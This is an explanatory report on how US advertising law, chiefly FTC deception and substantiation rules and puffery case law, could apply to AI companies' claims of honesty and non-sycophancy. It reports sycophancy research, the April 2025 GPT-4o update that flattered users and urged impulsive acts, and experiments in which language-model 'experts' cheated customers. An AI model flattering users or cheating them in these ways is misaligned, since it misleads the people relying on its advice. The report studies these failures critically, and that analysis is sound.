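# How claims that an AI product is honest or non-sycophantic could be substantiated and policed

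## What AI companies claim about honesty, and why it is hard to check

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answer questions, draft documents and give advice in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system that its maker trains first to predict the next word in vast amounts of text and then to hold a useful conversation. People ask these assistants about their health, money and family disputes, so the companies compete on their assistants' character as well as their skill. They tell buyers that their assistants are truthful, admit what they do not know, do not flatter, and give answers that no advertiser or owner has influenced.

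Statements like these are advertising, and most countries forbid misleading advertising. Applying that rule to a car's fuel consumption is fairly routine because engineers have agreed ways of measuring it, but there is no agreed way to measure honesty. A company might, for example, advertise: "Our assistant tells you the truth, not what you want to hear. It is half as sycophantic as its leading rival." Checking this claim would require first defining its terms and then finding a way to measure honesty and sycophancy.

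### What the words mean

Sycophancy, in an AI system, is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or sound advice. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling an answer sycophantic when three conditions all hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering picture of themselves; the answer shifts toward that cue; and the shift weakens the answer's evidence, correction or candour about uncertainty. Under this rule, agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, and neither is speaking kindly to someone in grief. Helping a user build on a bad assumption without pointing it out can be sycophantic, even if every sentence in the answer is accurate. So far the rule has been tested only on a small set of 48 items.

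An AI system is accurate when what it asserts matches the facts. It is honest when what it asserts matches what it internally represents as true, so it can be honest but mistaken, like a witness with a bad memory. A hallucination is false or invented content that the system presents as fact, such as a citation to a court case that never happened. A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. A system with a poor grasp of a subject can still be well calibrated if its stated confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

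A model can improve in one of these qualities without improving in the others. In the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study of how the known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. The newest models have almost stopped inventing references, but they are more inclined to agree with the user than earlier models were.

### Four kinds of claim

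The marketing of 2025 and 2026 sorts fairly well into claims of truthfulness, calibrated confidence, non-sycophancy and independence.

On truthfulness, xAI's undated *Grok* product page has the headline "The truth-seeking AI assistant," which the company could presumably defend as describing an aim rather than a result. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (2025), Google's post introducing a new model, makes a more definite claim. In it, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind report that the model scored 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual accuracy. Based on that score and others, they describe the model as highly reliable across a vast range of topics, which is much more than a set of test questions can establish.

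In the same post, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu made the plainest non-sycophancy claim, writing that Gemini 3's answers involve "telling you what you need to hear, not just what you want to hear." Fortune (2025) covered the launch on 18 November 2025 and described the promise as one of less flattery and more direct insight. The post also credits the model with "reduced sycophancy", but gives no figure and refers readers to a separate technical document for more.

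Anthropic made a claim about calibrated confidence on 28 May 2026, when it announced *Claude Opus 4.8*. It called honesty one of the model's most prominent improvements and cited early testers who found the model "more likely to flag uncertainties about its work." It also said the model was around four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. That figure compares the model with one earlier Anthropic model on one kind of task, so a buyer who wants medical advice learns little from it. The trade site Techzine took "honesty" here to mean that the model's words match its actions and its own assessments more closely, which leaves open how often those assessments are right.

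OpenAI and Anthropic both claim that advertisers do not influence their chatbots' answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), dated 16 January, announced a test of labelled ads below answers for some American users and promised that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Anthropic responded with a pledge to keep Claude ad-free, which Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported on 4 February. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* (2026) rules out sponsored links, paid product placements and advertiser influence on responses. Anyone can see whether a sponsored link appears beside a conversation, but advertiser influence on the wording of an answer would leave no such trace.

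### How training on approval can reward agreement

Promises not to flatter users address a known defect in AI models, and explanations of that defect usually start with training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

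If people tend to prefer answers that side with them, those answers score well and the model drifts toward agreement, even if nobody in this process asks for flattery.

People do seem to prefer such answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot sycophantic for some participants and less so for others. People who had the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. A company that trains on ratings like these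 rewards the answers that had those effects.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before training on human preferences began. The models' developers had released a copy from each stage of training, and Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three published sycophancy tests on every copy. After fine-tuning on example responses, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

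These are small research models, so approval signals may still contribute to flattery in a commercial assistant that learns from the clicks of hundreds of millions of users. Even so, a company cannot show that its assistant has stopped flattering by announcing that it no longer trains on users' ratings, because the example responses that its own staff selected may teach the same habit.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

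OpenAI partly blamed approval signals for a problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

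OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI treated flattery as the lesser problem and said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) treats the episode as a case of a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval.

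The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy until then.

Before release, OpenAI's standard test sets gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. This matters to anyone weighing a marketing claim, because OpenAI had published a standard without measuring whether its product met it.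 The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat failures of behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

Users helped expose the April update, and OpenAI thanked those who had spoken up, but that flattery was blatant. Milder forms are harder to catch, partly because they feel like good service, as the ratings in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest. Candour, meanwhile, can put users off. After Opus 4.8 was released with a greater readiness to admit mistakes, Gizmodo's *Claude Got an ‘Honesty’ Upgrade* (2026) found users who disliked it, including one who missed the days when the assistant was wrong without saying so.

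Users also discover errors late, or never. They can look up a date they doubt, but they have nothing to look up when a model tells them they were right to cut off a sister. A single reply also can't reveal a pattern in such advice. Cheng and colleagues found one by testing 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases on average.

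No two users have quite the same product, because assistants adjust to custom instructions and to what they have stored from earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Often the surest sign that an assistant is bending to its user is that someone with the opposite opinion gets the opposite answer, but neither user sees the other's answer. Anecdotes therefore conflict. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported complaints from users that ChatGPT flattered as much as ever, but the reviewer's own five tests suggested otherwise. The phrase "half as sycophantic" in the invented advertisement refers to a rate across a great many conversations, which five tests cannot establish. Researchers have built larger tests for this purpose, but those have difficulties of their own.

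AI products also change after customers test them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not announce the April one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A company can also alter an assistant without retraining it. United Nations University's *Grok 3's Brush with Censorship* describes how xAI's "truth-seeking" assistant for a time had an instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's owner, in connection with misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after it came to light, but a customer who had tested Grok carefully a month earlier would have had no warning of it.

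Independence may be the hardest of the four qualities for an outsider to judge. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that users without access to the training data or fine-tuning cannot audit whether someone has skewed the answers to favor a product. Anthropic made much the same point in its own pledge, saying that users may struggle to tell which recommendations have a commercial motive when ads influence a model's responses. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported that the ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. This is evidence that users still believed its promise of independence, but trust scores cannot show whether OpenAI was keeping that promise.

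### Credence goods

Economists call products like this credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it and judge a restaurant after eating there, but the buyer of a credence good may be unable to judge its quality even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives medical treatment, repairs and a taxi ride in an unknown city as examples. A passenger who reaches the destination still cannot tell whether the driver took the long way round. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) note in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer still worries after the repair is done and the bill is paid.

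In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) applies the idea to AI, arguing that when people rely on a language model as their main source of expert knowledge, the model becomes an expert whose expertise they cannot adequately evaluate. The standard economic model behind Erlei's experiments shows what happens in such a market when nothing restrains the expert. A customer has a big problem or a small one, with equal chances, and gains 10 if an expert solves it. A thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. Because the customer cannot tell which treatment they got, a self-interested expert always supplies the cheap one and bills for the thorough one. Customers foresee this and expect a cure only half the time, worth 5 on average. They keep 1.6 if they don't buy, so the highest whole-number price they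 will pay is 3. At that price the customer nets 2 and the expert 1, for a total of 3, compared with 6 if the expert treated customers honestly.

Markets with human experts usually do better than this, because people are more honest than the theory assumes. When language models played both sides in Erlei's experiments, the expert models consistently tried to cheat unless their instructions gave weight to the customer's interests. In a later version, human experts could choose an objective for the model that acted for them. Experts who chose objectives that gave weight to customers' interests won the business when customers could see the choice, but the gain disappeared when they could not. A statement about an AI system's objective can therefore be worth a lot to buyers if they have some reason to believe it.

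The comparison with mechanics and doctors is imperfect because an AI company may not know how its own product behaves. A mechanic knows whether the part needed replacing, but OpenAI did not know how badly the model would flatter users when it released the April update. So a company can sincerely make a false claim about its product. A rule that only required sellers to disclose what they know would not have caught such a claim, because someone has to measure the model's behavior first.

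### Who polices the claims

*Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026), drawing on work by Cathy Wessells, notes that buyers of credence goods generally trust an independent third party more than the producer. This is an argument for outside certification or regulation. For AI assistants, much of the work falls to bodies that police all kinds of business claims. Consumer regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, investigate misleading claims and can act to stop them. State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws and can sue companies. Advertising self-regulators, which the industry funds, rule on complaints about particular advertisements but usually cannot fine anyone. Rivals can bring such complaints or sue, and the "leading rival" in the invented advertisement would have the skill and motive to test whether "half as sycophantic"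 is true. Investors can sue if false statements about a product led them to overpay for a company's shares.

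## When a statement about honesty counts as a factual claim

Before anyone can demand proof that an AI assistant is honest, they have to show that its maker stated this as a fact. American law holds sellers to their factual claims but not to puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that no sensible buyer would rely on it. For example, "the world's friendliest chatbot" is puffery, while "answers in under two seconds" is a factual claim. Words such as "honest", "truthful" and "objective" are harder to classify, and judges have disagreed about them.

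### How the FTC reads an advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission's test for deception comes from a policy statement it sent to a congressional committee (FTC, 1983). The agency still applied the same test in its policy on advertisements disguised as other content (FTC, 2016).

Under this test, a company deceives people if something it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable buyer in that situation. The point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect which products people buy or how they use them. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled or that the company intended to mislead, so an AI company that sincerely misjudges its own model can still break the rule.

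If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. A reading can be reasonable even if most people do not share it, and an advertisement that misleads a significant minority is deceptive. The FTC does not hold sellers responsible for outlandish readings, such as the belief that every Danish pastry comes from Denmark. "Truthful" has two reasonable meanings, because some buyers will take it to mean that the assistant does not lie and others that its answers are correct. A company with good evidence of honesty but none of accuracy could not substantiate the second meaning.

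The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, not phrase by phrase. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, since many people read only the headline. Litton Industries, which made microwave ovens, once advertised a survey of service technicians and disclosed in small print that it covered only Litton-authorized agencies. The Commission found the small print inadequate. An AI company runs a similar risk if it announces an "honesty score" in large type and explains in a footnote that the score comes from trivia questions.

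An express claim states a fact outright, while an implied claim is a message that reasonable consumers take from an advertisement that never states it. For example, a Listerine label had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that this implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. When the meaning is not plain from the advertisement, the FTC can use expert opinion, surveys or copy tests, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they understood. The FTC also treats the sale of a product as an implied claim that it is fit for its purpose. Under a more contested theory, a chatbot's own answers carry an implied promise of accuracy.

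Companies can also claim to have evidence, either openly, with words such as "proven", "measured" or "tests show", or by implication. The Commission found that many advertisements for the painkiller Anacin conveyed that its superiority had been proven, although they generally did not use the word "established". A bar chart of several models' sycophancy scores would probably have the same effect. Buyers also assume that an advertiser has grounds for a bare factual claim, so an advertiser without a reasonable basis is deceiving them even if the claim happens to be true.

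A comparative claim is also about someone else's product. "Less sycophantic than our rival" implies that someone tested both assistants in the same way, which is hard to do fairly when nobody agrees on the test. Sycophancy has no equivalent of the FTC's rule for home insulation, which sets one test method and requires sellers to disclose the resulting figure. The FTC adopted that rule because insulation sellers had no standard measure of insulating ability.

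The FTC generally does not act against puffery or honest opinions whose source and limits buyers understand. It can act on an opinion if the seller does not hold it, misstates the basis for it, or phrases it so that buyers reasonably take it as fact. It also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, so a company that says it "believes" its own model is honest could be making a factual claim.

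A seller cannot always defend a claim by calling it puffery. One seller described a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was mere puffery. The Commission accepted that people often use "miracle" loosely, but found that, alongside the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would make buyers more likely to believe the antenna was better than others.

Competitors who sue each other over advertising also argue about puffery. In *Blue Buffalo Company Ltd. v. Nestlé Purina Petcare Co*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2015) describes a dispute between two pet-food makers. The test was whether a reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on the boast. She notes that this is usually a question of fact, so judges should not normally decide it on a motion to dismiss, the defendant's first chance to end a case. A company with a good puffery defense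 may therefore have to litigate for some time before a court rules on it.

### Why courts disagree about "honest" and "objective"

Many of the best-known puffery rulings come from shareholder suits arguing that a company's false claims about its integrity misled investors about its stock. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019), Judge José Cabranes of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered a health insurer's code of ethics, in which executives spoke of a responsibility to act with integrity in all they did. The insurer received more than 75 notices of Medicare violations between April 2014 and December 2015, and regulators suspended its enrollment of Medicare patients in January 2016.

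Cabranes called the language in the code a textbook example of puffery. He also rejected claims based on the company's annual reports, which mentioned compliance "policies and procedures" and "significant resources". He contrasted those generic phrases with an earlier case in which investors could reasonably rely on what JinkoSolar had told them, because the company had described its pollution equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day.

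Goldman Sachs's shareholders sued over similar statements, including "Integrity and honesty are at the heart of our business" (quoted in Law & Crime). They said the bank had made these statements while misrepresenting how it handled conflicts of interest. *What's a Nice Company like Goldman Sachs Doing in the Supreme Court?* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021) reports that when the case reached the Supreme Court in 2021, Justice Samuel Alito suggested such statements were like saying "We are a nice company".

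In Goldman, the Supreme Court considered whether the statements had affected the share price, which determined whether the shareholders could sue as a class. It did not settle what counts as puffery, though lawyers sometimes cite the decision as if it had. *Supreme Court Holds that Generic Nature of Alleged Misstatements Should Be Considered* (Allerhand, Neuwirth and colleagues, 2021) quotes the holding that a statement's generic nature is often important evidence of whether it affected the price. The Second Circuit then vacated the class certification, according to Justia's *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2021), and the litigation continued.

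The credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) was less successful with the puffery argument in *United States v. McGraw-Hill* (2013). S&P grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The Justice Department sued S&P and its parent company, McGraw-Hill, alleging that S&P had promised objective, independent ratings while adjusting its methods to keep the business of the banks that paid for the ratings. S&P responded that its promises were puffery and that investors should not have relied on them.

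Judge David Carter, in California, refused to dismiss the Justice Department's lawsuit against S&P. In the order, quoted in Legal Newsline's *Federal judge gives DOJ's lawsuit against S&P the green light*, he called S&P's argument "deeply and unavoidably troubling". The argument implied that people who needed objective ratings should have believed none of the agency's many assurances of objectivity. Carter treated the "shalls" and "must nots" in S&P's published policies as assertions about current practice. He considered them "designed to induce reliance", as Quinn Emanuel's *November 2013 Securities Litigation Update* (2013) reports. He ruled only that the government could try to prove S&P had lied. S&P and its parent settled with the Justice Department and the states in February 2015 for $1.375 billion, according to the law firm Burr.

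Yet S&P had already won with the same defense in New York. McGraw-Hill's shareholders had sued over S&P's references to "independent and objective analysis", and in 2012 the Second Circuit dismissed these as puffery in *Boca Raton Firefighters & Police Pension Fund v. Bahash*. The shareholders tried again with evidence from the Justice Department's suit, but the court kept to its view in a further order, *Boca Raton Firefighters and Police Pension Fund v. Bahash* (2014). Judge Chester Straub dissented because he thought the new evidence could show that S&P had not believed its statements when it made them.

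Much of the difference comes from the statements each side put before the judge. In one passage the Second Circuit quoted, from a 2004 conference call, a McGraw-Hill representative told investors that S&P's new code underscored its dedication to independent decisions. The Justice Department relied on the code and policies themselves. A rule that forbids analysts from doing something is far easier to compare with their conduct than a remark about dedication.

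The two cases also differed in who might have relied on the statements. The shareholders had bought stock in McGraw-Hill, whereas the government's case concerned investors who bought mortgage securities that S&P had rated. Those investors valued a rating mostly for its objectivity. Someone who pays for an AI assistant because it is supposed to be honest is in much the same position. However, the Second Circuit rejected a version of this argument. The shareholders had stressed that the statements concerned the rating service and not McGraw-Hill's general character, and the judges replied that whether a statement is puffery depends on how generic its words are.

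Another federal judge in New York let shareholders of Moody's, S&P's main competitor, sue over its claims of independence, partly because Moody's had listed checkable steps it was taking to stay independent. The split is therefore not simply between shareholders and everyone else. Even words of judgment can have some factual content. *Justice or Retribution* (Constantine, 2014) quotes a New York ruling that credit ratings are not objectively measurable facts but are more than mere puffery, such as a preference for one cuisine.

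Shareholder cases are an uncertain guide to advertising because the legal tests differ. A shareholder has to prove that the company intended to deceive or was reckless, that the statement significantly changed the total mix of information available to a reasonable investor, that investors relied on it, and that it caused them a loss. The FTC needs to prove none of this, and it presumes that express claims matter to buyers. The same sentence could therefore count as puffery in an annual report and as a factual claim on a subscription page.

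The Second Circuit still uses the doctrine in investor suits, as it did in a case about Norfolk Southern's train derailment in Ohio (Mealey's, *2nd Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Suit Over Norfolk Southern's Alleged Misstatements*, 2026).

### The invented advertisement, phrase by phrase

The FTC's first step with any advertisement is to identify the representations in it. The invented one has only two sentences but makes several.

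"Our assistant tells you the truth" is the hardest statement to classify. By itself it might pass as a slogan, since most people know that chatbots make mistakes and few would read it as a guarantee of every answer. But it is in the present tense and concerns the assistant's main function, whereas xAI's "truth-seeking" at least arguably describes a goal. Some reasonable buyers would expect accuracy and others honesty, so the company would be wise to have evidence for both.

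The phrase "not what you want to hear" makes the sentence much more definite. It means that the assistant does not bend its answers to please buyers, which a tester can check by asking the same question from opposite points of view. This is probably a factual claim even without the number that follows. Google's similar line about Gemini 3, "not just what you want to hear", leaves room for some pleasing answers because of the word "just", which many customers would not notice.

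"Half as sycophantic as its leading rival" is an express claim, and a puffery defense would fail. It also implies that a test exists, that it covered both assistants under the same conditions, that it resembled ordinary use, and that the result applies to the versions now on sale. Buyers will also assume that "leading rival" means a particular product. If most of them think of the best-known chatbot, a comparison with a weaker product will not substantiate the claim.

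Putting the two sentences together creates a further claim. A reader who sees a measured comparison right after "tells you the truth" may assume that the company has measured truthfulness too, much as Listerine's maker led buyers to infer from its claims about germs that the product worked against colds. A low sycophancy score cannot support that further claim, because an assistant that never flatters anyone can still be wrong.

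### Five other wordings

Companies have many ways to make roughly the same pitch, and small changes in wording affect how much they have to prove.

| Wording | Likely reading | What needs proof |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI you can trust" | Puffery, if it stands alone | Nothing, unless the rest of the advertisement gives "trust" a definite meaning |
| "We train our assistant to be honest" | A fact about the company's work, with an implied claim about the result | That the training happens and, probably, that it works |
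| "It tells you when you're wrong" | An express claim about behavior | That it generally does so in ordinary use |
| "Proven to flatter less" | A claim that a test exists, with an unfinished comparison | The test, its result, and superiority over whatever buyers think the comparison is with |
| "Wrong in fewer than 1% of answers" | An express, numerical claim of accuracy | The error rate across the kinds of questions that buyers ask |

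The slogan "An AI you can trust" describes no behavior that anyone could test, so it needs no proof by itself, but it can need proof when it is aimed at certain audiences. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group by its effect on an ordinary member of that group, and it regards terminally ill people as especially susceptible to exaggerated promises of a cure. If a company used the slogan to sell a medical chatbot to cancer patients, many of them could reasonably take "trust" to mean that the advice was medically sound.

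A company might defend "we train our assistant to be honest" as a statement about effort. I doubt that defense would succeed, since customers care about training only because of how it affects the answers.

The error-rate claim is the easiest of the five to get wrong, although its exactness makes it look the most responsible. A score of 99 percent on trivia questions would not support it, because "answers" covers everything people ask, including legal questions and family quarrels. The company would also have to decide whether a refusal counts as an answer, since an assistant could reach a very low error rate by declining anything difficult. Even a well-supported error rate would not show that the assistant is honest.

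### Staying vague

Treating only specific statements as factual claims does, to a large extent, reward evasion. A company that publishes a figure has to defend it, while a competitor that talks about trust does not, so a cautious lawyer will remove the figures and keep the vague language. Cigna won because its statements were generic, and more candid language about its compliance record could have made its position worse.

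In practice, a company that advertises its AI assistant as honest finds it hard to stay vague. Customers want to know what "honest" means, so the company explains in its launch posts and help pages that the assistant admits mistakes, flags uncertainty and challenges bad plans. That explanation gives the slogan a definite meaning. The FTC can read the slogan together with the charts, demonstrations and testimonials around it, as it read "electronic miracle" together with the seller's other claims.

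Repetition can also help turn a company's statement into a factual claim. Carter was struck by how many audiences had heard S&P's assurances, including investors, issuers, regulators and legislators. But repeating a vague statement does not by itself make it specific. Goldman's statements appeared in its annual reports and regulatory filings, and courts still had to consider how generic they were. Repetition seems to count for more when some versions are concrete, as S&P's written policies were.

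Vague wording gives less protection to a company that does not believe what it is saying. Under the FTC's policy, an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold is open to challenge. A company could therefore be challenged for advertising that "we think it's the most honest AI around" if its internal tests showed the assistant giving in to users most of the time.

The FTC is more cautious about suing over products that are cheap, often bought and easy to judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. This reason for caution is weaker for AI assistants. They may be cheap, and people use them daily, but users can't easily judge their honesty, so a seller who lies about it is less likely to lose customers.

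A company that says "an AI you can trust" everywhere and never elaborates would probably still avoid liability, but it would also give buyers very little reason to choose its product.

### Specifications, constitutions and system cards

AI companies also publish long documents that few people would call advertisements, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They often release a system card, a technical report with test results, alongside a new model.

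The FTC's authority extends to commercial speech, and a document's title does not settle whether it qualifies. To decide, the FTC traditionally uses factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. A document that names a product, describes its qualities and comes from the company that sells it looks fairly commercial, though the company could reply that it was writing for researchers and policymakers.

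It makes more sense to classify individual sentences than the whole document. "The assistant should not flatter users" states an aim, which does not become false when the assistant flatters someone. Carter treated the rules in S&P's code as facts about current practice, but S&P could give its analysts orders and discipline those who disobeyed. An AI developer has no such direct control over a model, so a rule for the model is weaker evidence of what the model does.

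The statements most like S&P's are therefore those about the company's own conduct, such as "we train every model on these principles" or "we test for sycophancy before each release". At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had a published rule against sycophancy but no test for it. A company in that position could defend the aim as sincere, but could not truthfully have claimed to be testing for sycophancy. A company also turns a long list of aims into factual claims about its product if it advertises that its assistant "follows our published principles".

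System cards contain the plainest factual claims, because they report scores. Their readers are mostly specialists, and the FTC would take that into account, as it does with drug advertisements addressed to doctors. A specialist knows that a result on one sycophancy test does not describe every conversation. When a company copies the same score into an app-store listing, the readers are ordinary customers, and a caveat on page 90 of the system card is unlikely to correct any false impression the score gives them.

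## How much evidence US law requires before a claim is made

In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual claim about its product before making the claim. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation, and the amount the law requires a reasonable basis. An AI company that wants to advertise low sycophancy must therefore test for it first. How good the test must be depends mostly on what the company claims and how much harm the claim could do if it were false.

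### The reasonable-basis rule

The FTC's rule that advertisers need a reasonable basis for a product claim before making it began with a 1972 decision involving Pfizer. Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn remedy, Un-Burn, anesthetized nerves in sunburned skin, but had not scientifically tested it beforehand. The Commission held that making such a claim without a reasonable basis was unfair to buyers. It reasoned that a manufacturer can test a product once, while each buyer would have to repeat the test alone, and most could not. The Commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but kept the rule.

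The FTC (1984) restated the rule in a policy statement that its commissioners still cite. A firm must "possess and rely upon" its evidence before it publishes the claim, so a study that nobody at the company had looked at would not satisfy the rule.

To decide how much evidence is reasonable, the FTC weighs six considerations, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors: the type of claim, the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of producing the evidence, and the amount of evidence experts in the field would expect. An advertiser has little excuse for skipping a cheap test if a false claim could injure people. The FTC can accept less evidence when mistakes would do little harm and a perfect study would be too expensive, because a stricter demand would mainly keep useful information from buyers.

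ANA (2024), a trade association for national advertisers, describes the experts' view as typically the most important factor in deciding how much evidence is required. This is awkward for AI companies because, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing.

If an advertisement says "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC also expects the advertiser to have at least the level of evidence mentioned, whatever the six factors would otherwise require. "Proven to flatter less" therefore needs stronger evidence than "flatters less". The FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same standard to comparative advertisements as to any others, and objects to industry codes that require stronger evidence for them. A company that advertises "half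 as sycophantic as its leading rival" therefore needs evidence about both products, but the comparison doesn't require stronger evidence.

Evidence gathered after a claim is published has limited value. If a company publishes a claim in March and runs its first proper test in June, it broke the law in March even if the test shows that the claim was true all along. The FTC may still consider the June test when deciding whether the case is worth bringing, and it will often drop the matter if the claim is true. It may also use later evidence to judge whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered in practice, or to write a narrower order. But a company may not replace inadequate evidence with an entirely new case for its claim. Timing is irrelevant only when the FTC charges that a claim is false rather than unsupported.

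Buyers see very little of this evidence. The FTC asks individual companies for it in private letters or formal demands, and rarely makes such an investigation public before completing it. The basic rule requires a company to have evidence for a claim like "half as sycophantic," but it doesn't give customers a right to see the test behind the claim.

### Claims that need clinical trials

The FTC usually requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence" for health claims. The evidence needed to meet that standard depends on the claim, and a long dispute over pomegranate juice shows how strict the standard can be.

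POM Wonderful advertised its juice and supplements as able to treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company had spent more than $35 million on research, but the FTC found many of the advertisements deceptive, partly because POM had promoted encouraging results from small studies that larger ones had failed to confirm. The FTC ordered POM to have at least two randomized controlled trials before it made another claim about disease. In these trials, researchers assign people by chance to the product or to a comparison such as a placebo, so a difference between the groups is likely to come from the product.

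POM appealed, and in 2015 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the finding of deception. It agreed that disease claims needed at least one randomized trial. It rejected the blanket requirement of two, because the First Amendment protects truthful advertising and the FTC had not justified suppressing a claim that one large, well-run trial supported. The government can therefore require expensive evidence when people might rely on a drink to treat cancer, but it must justify each additional requirement.

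An AI developer could use test results as selectively as POM used studies. If the developer runs twenty sycophancy tests on a new model, one will probably make the model look good. An advertisement based on that test alone would have the same weakness as POM's, however much the developer had spent on the other nineteen.

In January 2016, the brain-training company Lumos Labs settled FTC charges that it lacked the scientific evidence to support its advertising. The company had claimed that its Lumosity games were scientifically proven to improve performance at work and school and to help delay memory loss and dementia. It agreed to pay $2 million and to support future claims of this kind with human testing that was randomized, controlled and, as far as practicable, blinded, meaning that participants and researchers did not know who was in which group.

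Players could see their game scores rising, but not whether the games were helping them remember more at work. It was even harder to tell whether the games were preventing dementia, since they might never have developed it anyway. The rising scores made both benefits easier to believe. The FTC required evidence of the benefits themselves, in the settings the advertisements described. A company that trains its assistant until it does well on a published sycophancy test faces the same difficulty, since a better score does not establish that the assistant has become franker with someone asking about a divorce.

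### Workado's 98 percent

The FTC has applied these rules to several AI products, mostly through consent orders. A company that signs one usually neither admits nor denies the allegations, and the order binds only that company. Courts have therefore not tested the FTC's reasoning in these cases, but the orders set out what evidence the agency considers adequate for claims about an AI product.

Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not tested the model inside the tool, which students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The students had trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

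The 98.3 percent figure came from the students' tests on academic writing, but Workado's customers were mainly checking marketing copy and other ordinary prose. On a mix of human and AI-generated non-academic text, the model's best accuracy in the students' tests was 74.5 percent, and it correctly identified only 53.2 percent of the AI-generated text. The students had published these weaker results too, so Workado could have found them without running its own tests.

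When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53 percent as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content. Strictly, that figure is a detection rate, the share of AI-generated texts that the model caught. Accuracy also counts the human texts that it correctly left alone. If both figures came from one test set with equal numbers of human and AI-generated texts, the model cleared about 96 percent of the human ones. A detector that misses nearly half of AI-generated texts is not worth paying for, so the mix-up does not weaken the FTC's case much. But the FTC treated two measures as one in a case about a misleading number, and "sycophancy rate" is at least as easy to misread as "accuracy".

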